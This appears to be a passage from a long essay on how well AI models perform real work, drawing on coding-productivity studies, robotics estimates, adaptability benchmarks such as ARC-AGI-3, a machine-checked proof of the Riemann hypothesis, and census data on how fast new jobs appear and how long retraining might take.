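Programming is the occupation where employers have used models most heavily, so it best shows what happens when a model becomes good at a central task in a job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests (proposed changes accepted into the official version of a program) per engineer within a year.

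The company nearly doubled its output in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% on first using AI. It kept rising with use, to roughly 1.5 times the earlier level under the study's strict controls for changes that affected everyone. Longer working time explained at most a fifth of the increase. The extra pull requests were larger than before, and more of them added features or fixed bugs. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

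Models wrote most of the code, but the developers still had work to do. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Automated reviews soon covered more of them than human reviews did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but that share doesn't measure whether code that works now will be hard to maintain.

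The study also found that output rose most in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022 and hardly at all in older ones. Patel and Byrnes would expect this, because old code often contains undocumented decisions that a newcomer has to learn. But old code may also need fewer new features or more careful testing, and the study doesn't separate these explanations. The gain in output grew as developers gained experience with AI, and it was not clearly larger after any of three major model releases. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from people learning to work with the models rather than from better models.

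More code doesn't have to mean as much more finished software, because coding is only part of the work behind a release.

Suppose that coding makes up a third of that work, that AI makes coding three times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. Releases then become more frequent by a factor of only

1 ÷ (2/3 + 1/9) ≈ 1.3.

Even if coding took no time, the job would get done 1.5 times as fast. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it with users and take responsibility when it fails, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at the whole job.

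### Physical work

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, which take up 34% of all working hours. Most can do them only in limited settings. Driving and warehouse work rank high, while robots can do little of a nurse's or general repairer's work even under highly controlled conditions.

Price is a bigger obstacle than one would expect from these figures. Robots are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. The estimate for ability counts a task if any autonomous machine can do it, so it describes a collection of specialised systems.

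Language models trained mainly on text can control robots to some extent, but their success depends heavily on how they are connected to the robot. In Anthropic's own tests, language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and object-handling tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. Newer models were much better at adjusting their approach, but even they could not control a humanoid robot without such a controller. The models seem able to work out the next step in a task but seem to lack the motor skills to carry it out.

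Developers can supply those movements by recording enough demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges explains that an operator performs a task through the robot hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings. He had expected tasks such as inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but more video demonstrations were enough. This supports Douglas's view that robotics mainly lacks data. But the resulting skills can be narrow. A repairer finds a different problem in every house, and recording hundreds of demonstrations for each one would be impractical.

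### Work that software can't easily check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily verified results and what it can do on open-ended ones. They cite tests in which agents had to carry out long, messy projects, including AI research. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Such a gap would be unsurprising if progress depends on reinforcement learning, which works best where software can score thousands of attempts.

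There is good evidence that current systems do much better on advanced mathematics than on remote work. GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while the best published result on the Remote Labor Index is 15.8%. The difficulty of checking the work can't fully explain this gap. No simple program can grade a compliance report, yet experts preferred a model's products to a professional's on GDPval. The GDPval tasks came with a clear request and all the necessary material. The open-ended projects also required the agents to decide what was worth doing and to notice when an approach had failed, which is much closer to the parts of a job that GDPval leaves out.

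It is harder to tell whether the gap between checkable work and work that people have to judge is growing, because no common scale measures both. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in under a year, so models are improving quickly on at least some work that people have to judge. Scores on many checkable tests are already close to the maximum, so the gap would appear to shrink even if models kept improving at checkable work by solving famous open problems.

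Another explanation for AI's limited effect on jobs is that employers are slow to use what it can already do. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that useful inventions can take decades to spread, especially where mistakes endanger people. Patwardhan and colleagues similarly point out that the spread of electricity, aeroplanes and computers required changes in regulation, habits and procedures. Kapoor and colleagues hold this view alongside their claim about open-ended work. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will limit how fast it has effects.

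Slow adoption probably explains part of what happened to programmers. The company that He and colleagues studied put no limit on its developers' use of AI, but it still took ten months to double its output, and its reviewers ended up overloaded. A company that reorganised its reviewing and testing might get more from the same models. But slow adoption can't explain failures on the Remote Labor Index, where no manager or regulator restricts the agent. The agent has a brief, a computer, professional software and a whole day, and it fails because its work isn't good enough.

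### Which failures more data could fix

If a failure comes from gaps in training coverage, it should be specific to one kind of work and disappear once developers provide suitable training. Many failures in design, animation and robotics look like this. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 out of 1 on a test of converting printed string quartets into digital scores, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.84. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, the score rose from 83.3% to 95.9%. OpenAI says it gave Astra targeted training for professional settings, though it doesn't say which data produced these improvements. Gains this large within one generation suggest that the design of transformers did not cause the earlier model's failures.

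Failures on the Remote Labor Index give little support to Patel's view that models mainly lack the ability to learn on the job. A freelancer on a first project for a client hasn't had months to learn that client's habits either, and the brief contains what the freelancer needs. If models still fail at more than four-fifths of such projects, they must lack something besides long-term learning. In the first round, 36% of the agents' products were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files or similar faults. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Better checking would catch many such faults, and people don't need experience with a particular client to notice them.

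Signs that a model can't learn on the job are more likely to appear where a worker's history with one employer matters. The small gains in old code are one possible sign, and Patel's experience with video editing is another. Developers are trying to reduce the problem without changing the model's weights. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search its earlier context windows instead of relying on repeated summaries. This should preserve more of the reasons that Patel found missing from Claude Code's summaries, though the model still has to record the right reasons or find them again.

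GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and METR's tasks can't show how much existing jobs depend on learning from experience, because the model starts each task afresh. A model could get a perfect score on all of them and still be no better at a job after six months than in its first week.

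## How well current systems handle tasks they were not trained for

Most tasks in GDPval and METR's set are new instances of familiar work, which is the mildest of the three degrees of novelty. Researchers have also tested models on tasks where the surroundings have changed or the rules are hidden. During 2026, models improved faster on some of these tasks than on freelance projects.

### Familiar tasks in changed settings

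*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, September 2026) tested AI agents that controlled a computer by typing commands in a terminal. Each task came in two versions with the same instructions and grader, but in the second version something about the computer was different and nobody told the agent. The agent was in a similar position to an accountant who changes firms and knows her trade but not where the new firm keeps its files.

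GPT-5.5 did most of the work of building these pairs. It attempted an ordinary task several times, then listed the assumptions its attempts relied on, such as being able to save files in a particular folder. It then changed the computer so that one of these assumptions no longer held, for example by making the folder read-only. Singh and colleagues kept a pair only if the original solution failed on the changed computer, a revised solution worked, and GPT-5.5 solved the changed task in at least one fresh attempt. The final set has 140 pairs based on a task collection called Endless Terminals, 118 based on TB-Lite and 87 based on Terminal-Bench 2.

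Seven models tried every task five times. Changing the tasks lowered the average success rate by 30.7 percentage points on Endless Terminals, 26.0 on TB-Lite and 16.5 on Terminal-Bench 2. The table gives each model's percentage of successful attempts on the original tasks, then on the changed ones. The figure in brackets is the second percentage as a share of the first.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
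|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 (77%) | 93.2 → 71.7 (77%) | 88.8 → 79.7 (90%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 (66%) | 65.0 → 39.5 (61%) | 75.9 → 46.6 (61%) |
| Kimi 2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 (81%) | 83.6 → 58.3 (70%) | 73.8 → 61.4 (83%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 (83%) | 70.2 → 49.3 (70%) | 66.0 → 54.0 (82%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 (37%) | 52.7 → 17.6 (33%) | 28.0 → 13.3 (48%) |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 (49%) | 48.3 → 16.6 (34%) | 40.0 → 16.6 (42%) |
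| Mistral Large 3 | 64.5 → 23.6 (37%) | 32.4 → 10.3 (32%) | 21.1 → 6.9 (33%) |

Singh and colleagues conclude that a good score on the original tasks doesn't reliably predict how well a model adapts. GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, beats Kimi 2.6 on the original Endless Terminals tasks but trails it by 13 points on the changed ones. Overall, though, stronger models do adapt better. This is hard to see from the drop in points, because a model that solves 21% of the original tasks can't lose more than 21 points. By the shares in brackets, which are a fairer comparison, the four strongest models keep more than 60% of their successes in every collection, and the three weakest keep less than half.

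When the instructions for the Endless Terminals tasks stated what had changed, without advice on how to deal with it, the models recovered an average of 72% of the drop in performance. Without being told, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 each recognised that something was different in about 80% of their attempts, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its approach in 77.5% of attempts and Grok in only 47.1%. The weaker models were more likely to repeat a command that had already failed. More reasoning helped some of them. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% of the changed tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 61.9% at its highest, but Kimi did slightly worse at its highest setting than at its medium one.

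These drops are hard to compare with what an employer would see. Singh and colleagues compared models with one another and not with people, who also lose time when a familiar computer starts behaving oddly. Their method of choosing pairs also excluded every change that GPT-5.5 could never cope with, which probably makes that model look better than it is. GPT-5.5 was also already several versions old by December.

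The study also tested whether training can produce this kind of adaptability. Singh and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 ordinary terminal tasks. Its success on the original Endless Terminals tasks rose from 36.3% to 56.9%, but on the changed ones it rose only from 7.1% to 11.1%. When they replaced half of the ordinary tasks with changed versions of the other half, success on changed tasks reached 29.5%, and the model did no worse on the original ones. Amodei would expect variety in training to help far more than extra practice at ordinary work, as it did here. But the improvement carried over only weakly to TB-Lite, where success on changed tasks rose from 2.7% to 5.0%.

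### Games whose rules nobody explains

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system acquires a skill, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, runs them. The first two versions consisted of static puzzles in which the solver uses a few examples to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version, and that every task in the second was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. The best competition entry scored 53.5% on the first version in 2024 and 24% on the second in 2025, but Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner reached 91.25% on the second in December 2026.

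ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a set of games with no instructions and no stated goal. At each step the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. The player has to work out by playing what the shapes represent, what each action does and what counts as winning. The games rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can be counted. People can solve all of them, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

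The scoring rewards learning quickly. For each level that a model completes, the score is

(human actions ÷ model's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1% for the level, as The Decoder explains. If a model completed every level but took 26% more actions than people, it would score 63%.

The table shows how scores have changed since the launch. Under the common set-up, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models, a model can carry only its own notes from one move to the next. The other set-up also keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and condenses it when it gets too long.

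| Published (2026) | Model | Common set-up | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, gives the March and July figures. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the May figure, and Faisal gives the December figures.

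OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low July score on ARC-AGI-3, because the model had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the score tripled when the company kept the model's reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. So part of the early failure came from the software around the model, which discarded its reasoning between moves.

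At the same reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with only its own notes and 98.6% with its reasoning kept, so the notes must have been missing a lot that mattered. But better-organised notes can help. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and records the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. It runs a compressed open model on a single graphics card, with no training on the test games, and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard.

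Other teams went further by building elaborate software around a model. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and plan moves inside it. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, this reached 99% on the public games. NVIDIA (2026) reports raising Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% with a general agent system. ARC Prize keeps custom software off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the engineers'. That rule is reasonable for a test, but an employer wouldn't care where the ability came from, as long as engineers didn't have to build new software for each new job. The set-up that keeps a model's reasoning meets that condition, since nothing in it is specific to games.

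With that set-up, the best models now learn these games about as well as people do. GPT-6 Astra, whose weights stayed fixed throughout, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and made up its own shorthand to keep track of them.

It is harder to know how unfamiliar the games were. The official scores come from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, so a model can't have memorised them. But developers can generate any number of similar games for RL, and the jump from 7.78% to 62.7% between two OpenAI models within about two months could have come from such training, from better general reasoning or from both. In Chollet's terms, practice on similar games would raise the experience in the denominator, so the same score would count for less. Results on the still puzzles give some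 reason to suspect such practice. A model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, so a system can solve a fair share of these puzzles while knowing almost nothing about the world.

Even a model that had practised on thousands of games would have to discover the rules of the next one, which is a real form of adaptability, though perhaps a narrow one. The first search-engine optimisers similarly tried to discover a hidden ranking rule by changing a page and seeing what happened. But a game responds to each move at once, whereas a search engine could take weeks to show the effect of a change, and by then rivals would have changed their pages too.

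### New meanings learned from context

Tasks that need concepts absent from training are the hardest to test, because outsiders rarely know everything that a large model has read. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues avoided this problem in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (February 2026) by giving words invented meanings. They placed 16 or 25 unrelated words at random on an invisible grid or line, so that "city" might be two places above "wing". The model then read a long sequence of these words. For a grid, the sequence followed a random path from each word to one of its neighbours. Because the placement was random, the model could learn the words' positions only from that sequence.

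The four open models tested, with between 4 and 27 billion weights, did learn the positions in one sense. As the sequence got longer, their internal lists of numbers for neighbouring words grew more alike, until the lists reproduced the shape of the grid. The models could also continue the sequence with a suitable word. But when the sequence was in the user's message and the model had to reply a few tokens later, it often gave a wrong word, even though its internal map was just as accurate.

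Another experiment tested whether the models could use the map. After the sequence, they saw up to ten examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two places below it, and had to apply the rule to a new word. The open models mostly failed, getting only about 40% right on the smaller grid. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some of them got more than 75% right on that grid. So they could learn the rule and they had a map, but they could hardly use the two together, which is why Lepori and colleagues call such a map inert.

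Models that reason in writing did better when the words were on a line, but the accuracy of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro collapsed on grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost no mistakes when given the coordinates, so its difficulty also lay in inferring the map and using it. Lepori and colleagues suspect that making the new meanings available to earlier layers of the network would help. This fits the fact that results in a transformer can only move to higher layers.

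A grid is a familiar concept, and only the positions of the words were new. If models still failed at this, they would have little hope of learning a whole field from a textbook. But the study tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which date from 2025. The newest models can play ARC-AGI-3 well, which requires inferring a hidden structure from a series of moves and then planning with it. An agent that can run code could also reconstruct the grid with a short program. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a network uses new meanings poorly when it writes nothing down than it is evidence of what today's agents can do.

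A more direct experiment would be to train a model only on text from before a certain year and then teach it an idea that came later. A model trained on text up to 1985 could read an explanation of the web and then try to raise a page's search ranking. This is Byrnes's linear algebra test with a date as the filter. Success would be impressive if no later text had slipped in. Failure would be harder to interpret, because much less digital text survives from before 1985, so the model would be weaker at everything. The researchers would need a second model, trained on the same amount of text but with the later idea included, to find out how much of the failure came from the idea being new.

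### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a rougher test of the same kind, since their solutions can't be in the training data. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which says in effect that the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to a known formula. On 20 November 2026, a week after Patel wrote that models couldn't open up new fields, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step.

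The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof is correct. Certifying it did not require anyone to understand the argument. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted every step.

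A proof this long would hardly be possible without such checking. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the results depend on 1,484,729 separate definitions and statements. If each had just a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, and the errors were independent, the chance that all of them were right would be

(1 − 0.000001)^1,484,729 ≈ 23%.

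A checker that rejects every invalid step removes this problem completely. Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the same hypothesis had no machine check. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 035* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, the 940-page draft appeared on the same day as Alpöge's proof, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

The proof could be correct without containing new concepts. It starts from Sergei Stepanov's existing method for a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. That method requires a function with a repeated zero, which is easy to build with polynomials because they have derivatives. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so the new proof gets a similar effect from a long chain of theta lifts, an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested making the chain's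 length grow with the square root of the range of numbers considered.

So the method and the operation both existed, and the invention was a way to use one in place of the other. In an article that Torres summarises, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Alpöge thinks some of the ideas behind it are new. The proof looks like an extraordinary recombination of known concepts, with new ideas about how to connect them, but this judgement could change as mathematicians come to understand the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

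People also contributed a lot to the proof. Alpöge worked with Claude for months and says he steered the work towards the simpler case that suggested the argument, before Claude outpaced him near the end. The proof is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do by itself. OpenAI's October release of 377 mathematical results is better evidence, because most of them came from a single prompt. Hundreds of new results can't all have been lucky finds, although a list of successes doesn't show how many problems the models tried and failed to solve.

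ARC Prize's organisers interpret the year's mathematics in much the same way as Patel. According to Faisal, they think AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally, and they are designing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, to test whether models can create new ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, expects the same methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). If he is right, models could improve very quickly in a new occupation whose results software can check. Most new occupations probably won't start out that way, since somebody first has to work out what good results look like.

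### How much adaptation is possible with fixed weights

A model with fixed weights can now learn the rules of a game it has never seen and win in about as few moves as a person. Scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026 are therefore no longer good evidence that transformers can't adapt without retraining. Anyone who still argues that current systems can't learn new jobs has to identify something that a job requires and these games don't.

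The most obvious reason that success at new games may not carry over to jobs is that jobs last much longer. Patel's video editor learns for six months, and much of what she learns is a matter of taste that nobody scores. A game ends far sooner, and the model needs nothing from it afterwards. Even within single games, keeping the model's full reasoning made a difference of about 36 points for GPT-6 Astra. Over months of work, the model would have to condense its history repeatedly, and each time it could lose the reasons that Patel found missing. Models may also struggle when familiar work changes. Even GPT-5.5 failed about a quarter of the changed Endless Terminals tasks, compared with only 3% of the originals. An employee who coped that badly with every software update would need a lot of supervision, though newer models may do better.

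The games hardly test Byrnes's argument about depth, because they use core knowledge that any model has and require a player to combine only a few discovered rules at a time. The Riemann proof challenges his argument more seriously. Over several weeks, Claude and Alpöge built new results on top of other new results, which they kept in files outside the model's weights. Byrnes doubts that notes can support this kind of accumulation for long. He could reply that Claude already had the concepts needed to understand each intermediate result, which is how he explains success at long programming tasks. A later, shorter version of the proof gives this reply some support. Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted it on 25 November. It has about 76,000 lines, compared with 17 million in the original, so the chain of essential ideas must be much shorter than the original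 length suggests. That chain could still be longer than anything a new office job would demand.

The results also fit badly with the idea that models will be able to do every existing job before they can adapt to new ones. Claude Fable 5 produced acceptable work on 15.8% of freelance projects in July, and by December its successor, Fable 5.2, had scored 81.2% on games designed to be unfamiliar. A person with those two scores would seem to be a fast learner with large gaps in training, the opposite of a worker who can do every existing job but can't learn a new one. The comparison is loose, since a small game is far simpler than an animated advertisement. But if poor adaptability were the main limit on present systems, we would expect them to do worst on the unfamiliar games and best on work that people have been recording for decades.

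ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test the ability to invent concepts. That ability may matter less for new jobs than its difficulty suggests, because newcomers to an occupation are mostly taught its concepts. But newcomers also practise for months and keep what they learn, and short games and proofs that software can check don't measure whether a model could do the same.

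## How fast new kinds of work appear and how fast models can be retrained for them

Suppose models could do every existing job, but developers had to retrain them for each new one. This would matter more if more of the work was new at any time or if retraining took longer. If few jobs were new and developers retrained models quickly, the models could still do almost all work.

### Counting new job titles

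*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that had appeared since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs.

The estimate comes from an index that the US Census Bureau uses to classify the jobs people describe in their own words. Coders match each description to one of about 35,000 detailed titles, each of which belongs to one of several hundred official occupations. When coders keep seeing a title that fits nothing in the index, they report it, and managers add it if it is distinct and common enough. The Bureau doesn't mark the additions, so Autor and colleagues compared successive editions to find them, partly with software and partly by hand. They excluded rewordings such as "software applications developer", because the index already had "software developer".

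Tattooers entered the index in 1950, mental-health counsellors in 1970, artificial intelligence specialists in 2000 and sommeliers in 2010. People did these jobs earlier, but too few did for the Bureau to add a title. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as aeroplane inventor in 1910. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950.

The index doesn't show how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues therefore assumed that new titles have their proportional share of workers, so if 10 of the 200 titles in an occupation are new, 5% of its workers do new work. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses confidential survey answers from 2011 to 2023, matching each worker's own description of their job to the closest title. By this method, 18.3% of workers had titles added since 1970,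 compared with about a third by the older method. The new count is deliberately cautious, since it treats doubtful matches as old work. But the older method assumes that a new occupation has its full share of workers as soon as it enters the index, and most occupations start small. The 60% figure is therefore probably too high.

### Where new work comes from

To find out what causes new job titles, the 2024 study compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with each occupation's job titles, which indicate what it produces, and with an official description of its workers' tasks. A patent that resembles the titles probably improves or extends what the occupation offers. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails, for example, matched the occupation that includes fingernail technicians. A patent that resembles the tasks probably replaces labour, as a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear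 coat did for laundry workers.

New job titles appeared mostly in occupations with many patents for technologies that complemented what workers produced. Patents for technologies that replaced labour did not predict where new titles would appear. New titles also appeared more slowly in occupations where competition from Chinese imports reduced demand, and faster in those where population changes raised it.

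In the recent survey answers, only about a third of the workers in new job titles had one linked to a new technology. The others included conference planners and drama therapists, whose jobs seem to reflect changes in taste, income and population. Many new titles stay close to older work. A solar electrician adds some skills to an existing trade, and nail care is an old activity that became large enough to support specialists. Autor and colleagues say new work often involves changes like these "rather than a fundamentally new human endeavor". Most new jobs of the past eighty years may therefore have consisted of familiar tasks in a changed setting, with only a minority built on concepts missing from earlier records of work.

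### New tasks against automation

Autor and colleagues point out that the variety of work has grown, and that labour's share of income has risen in some decades and fallen in others. If machines took over tasks and nothing else changed, people would have fewer and fewer activities left to do, and labour's share would mostly fall. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published a model in 2018 that explains the difference by adding new tasks.

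In the model, the economy uses a range of tasks ordered from oldest to newest. Machines can do every task up to a point I, and people do the rest, up to the newest task, N. The range always has length 1, so an old task drops out whenever a new one is added, and people do a share N − I of the tasks. Automation raises I, which shrinks that share, while inventing new tasks raises N, which expands it. The model assumes people have the advantage in new tasks. Under some conditions their share is stable, because automation makes labour cheaper, and cheap labour makes further automation less profitable and new tasks for people more profitable.

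This changes if AI takes over every task a fixed time after it appears. Suppose that N rises by n a year and the delay is L years. Then I is always L years behind N, and people's share is

N − I = n × L.

People never run out of tasks, but they keep each one for only L years. Cheap labour no longer slows automation. People's share of tasks doubles if new tasks appear twice as fast and halves if developers retrain models twice as fast.

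### How much work a delay would leave to people

Putting numbers on this gives a rough illustration of how much work would be beyond models at any time. Suppose that each year new kinds of work replace a constant fraction r of the total. After t years, exp(−rt) of the work is still of the old kinds. If 40% of work in 2018 was of kinds that existed in 1940, then

exp(−78r) = 0.4, which gives r ≈ 1.2% a year.

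A model that is L years behind can't do the work that appeared in the last L years, so the share beyond it is

1 − exp(−rL).

The direct count implies slower turnover. If 18.3% of work in about 2017 was of kinds added since 1970, r is about 0.4% a year. The 1950 census gives almost the same rate, since 7.2% of workers then had job titles added since 1930. The table uses both estimates and a hypothetical turnover of 10% a year, to show a world where AI makes new work appear much faster.

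| Yearly turnover | One-year delay | Three-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (direct count) | 0.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| 1.2% (from the 60% estimate) | 1.2% | 3.5% | 11% |
| 10% (hypothetical) | 9.5% | 26% | 63% |

At past rates of turnover, a model three years behind could do more than 96% of all work, and an employer might hardly notice that it couldn't learn new jobs. If turnover were 10% a year, half of all work would be less than seven years old, and a model three years behind would leave about a quarter of all work to people.

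### Doubts about the turnover rate

Counting new job titles is a poor way to measure new tasks. Accountants wrote in ledgers in 1940 and used spreadsheets in 2018 under the same title, so the count misses new tasks in old occupations. It also treats every task in a new occupation as new, although most may be old.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that all new jobs consist of old tasks, rearranged but unchanged, if one divides the work finely enough. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI models, decides what result to aim for, drafts a request, reads the answer, judges it and chooses whether to try again. People did each of these things long before language models existed. Autor and Thompson disagree in *Beyond Job Displacement*, saying that occupations such as web designer and data scientist "aren't simply remixes of existing jobs" and that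 each brought a new field of expertise.

Both descriptions can be accurate because they divide work at different levels. Reading and judging are old activities, but a data scientist has to know what to look for, and that knowledge was new. A model would need that knowledge as well as the ability to do the small tasks. It would also have to combine the tasks in an unfamiliar way, and the small transformers that Goddard and colleagues trained on a narrow range of tasks often failed at new combinations of what they had been trained on. So even if Korinek and Suh are right about what new jobs consist of, a model might still need retraining to do them.

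AI could also make new work appear faster by speeding up invention, since new job titles followed inventions that extended what occupations could offer. But organisations may not keep up. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Arvind Narayanan describes how factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. The large gains came from rearranging the factory around the assembly line, with power delivered where it was needed, which took about forty years. Narayanan expects reorganising work around AI to take decades too, and says it has not really started even in software engineering.

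How fast people can learn also limits how fast new kinds of work can appear. If 10% of work turned over each year, half of all work would be less than seven years old, and workers would constantly be training for occupations that might not last. That turnover would be easier to sustain if machines did much of the new work, but then people would do less than the quarter of all work shown for them in the table.

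Models might invent new jobs themselves. The census index includes only work that people do, and Autor and colleagues acknowledge that automation may also create new tasks for machines, which they can't measure. If a model designed a new service and ran it from the start, it would produce records of the work immediately, and no person would ever hold the job. The model wouldn't need to be good at learning unfamiliar work, because a company could design the service around what the model already does well. Models could then do much new work as soon as it appeared. People would be left with work that was hard to redesign this way or that customers wanted a person to do.

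### How long retraining takes

Leading laboratories now release models often. OpenAI models appeared in the ARC-AGI-3 results two or three months apart, so customers shouldn't have to wait long for a model once a developer has trained it on a new kind of work. Training and safety testing add time before each release, so three to six months seems a reasonable guess for this stage.

Building the RL environments can take longer. At Mechanize's rate of about a week per task, 100 engineers could write 2,000 tasks in 20 weeks, but 20,000 tasks would take them almost four years. A developer could hire more engineers for an important occupation, though a new occupation has few experts to advise them. AI can do some of the building, as GPT-5.5 did for Singh and colleagues. With enough staff and help from AI, three months to a year seems plausible for a new occupation of moderate size.

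The longest wait may come before anyone starts building, while the new job grows large enough to justify the cost of the data and a developer notices it. The census index is a bad guide to how long this takes, because the Bureau adds job titles late. An AI company can watch job advertisements and its customers' requests, and might notice a fast-growing occupation within six months. A slower-growing occupation might take three years to justify the cost.

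These guesses add up to between one and four and a half years. The share of work beyond the models would then be between about 1% and 5% with turnover of 1.2% a year, and below 2% with the direct count's 0.4%. The true share would probably be lower, because the formula treats a new occupation as full-sized from the start, when it has few workers in its first years. An exception is work in occupations too small to repay the cost of the data, which people would keep doing.

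The delay also applies only to the part of a new job that a model can't learn from its context window. If a model could do half the work of a new occupation after reading a manual, every figure in the table would halve. Methods that let a model learn from its own work after release would shorten the delay further.

Employers could still wait longer than these figures suggest, because a model that can do a job may not do it dependably. Narayanan's research group measured reliability separately from accuracy for models released over about two years. They checked whether an agent succeeds every time on the same task, copes with small changes in its surroundings, can tell when it has failed, and fails in ways that people can repair. Accuracy rose dramatically over the period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time is far more useful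 if it always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, because an employer can then give it only those. If reliability keeps lagging, people will go on doing new jobs for some time after a model first becomes able to do them.

### What would happen to wages

Even if models could do almost everything, economists disagree about whether people would be well paid for the rest. In Korinek and Suh's model, tasks differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and machines can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially. The outcome depends on whether task complexity has a limit. If it doesn't, there is always some work machines can't yet do, and wages can rise forever if enough of it remains. If it does, perhaps because the brain's own computing power is finite, machines eventually do everything, and wages collapse to what an equivalent amount of machinery earns.

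Wages can collapse before that point, because workers who lose their old tasks crowd into the few that remain. In the model, labour stays scarce, and so earns more than machinery does, only as long as

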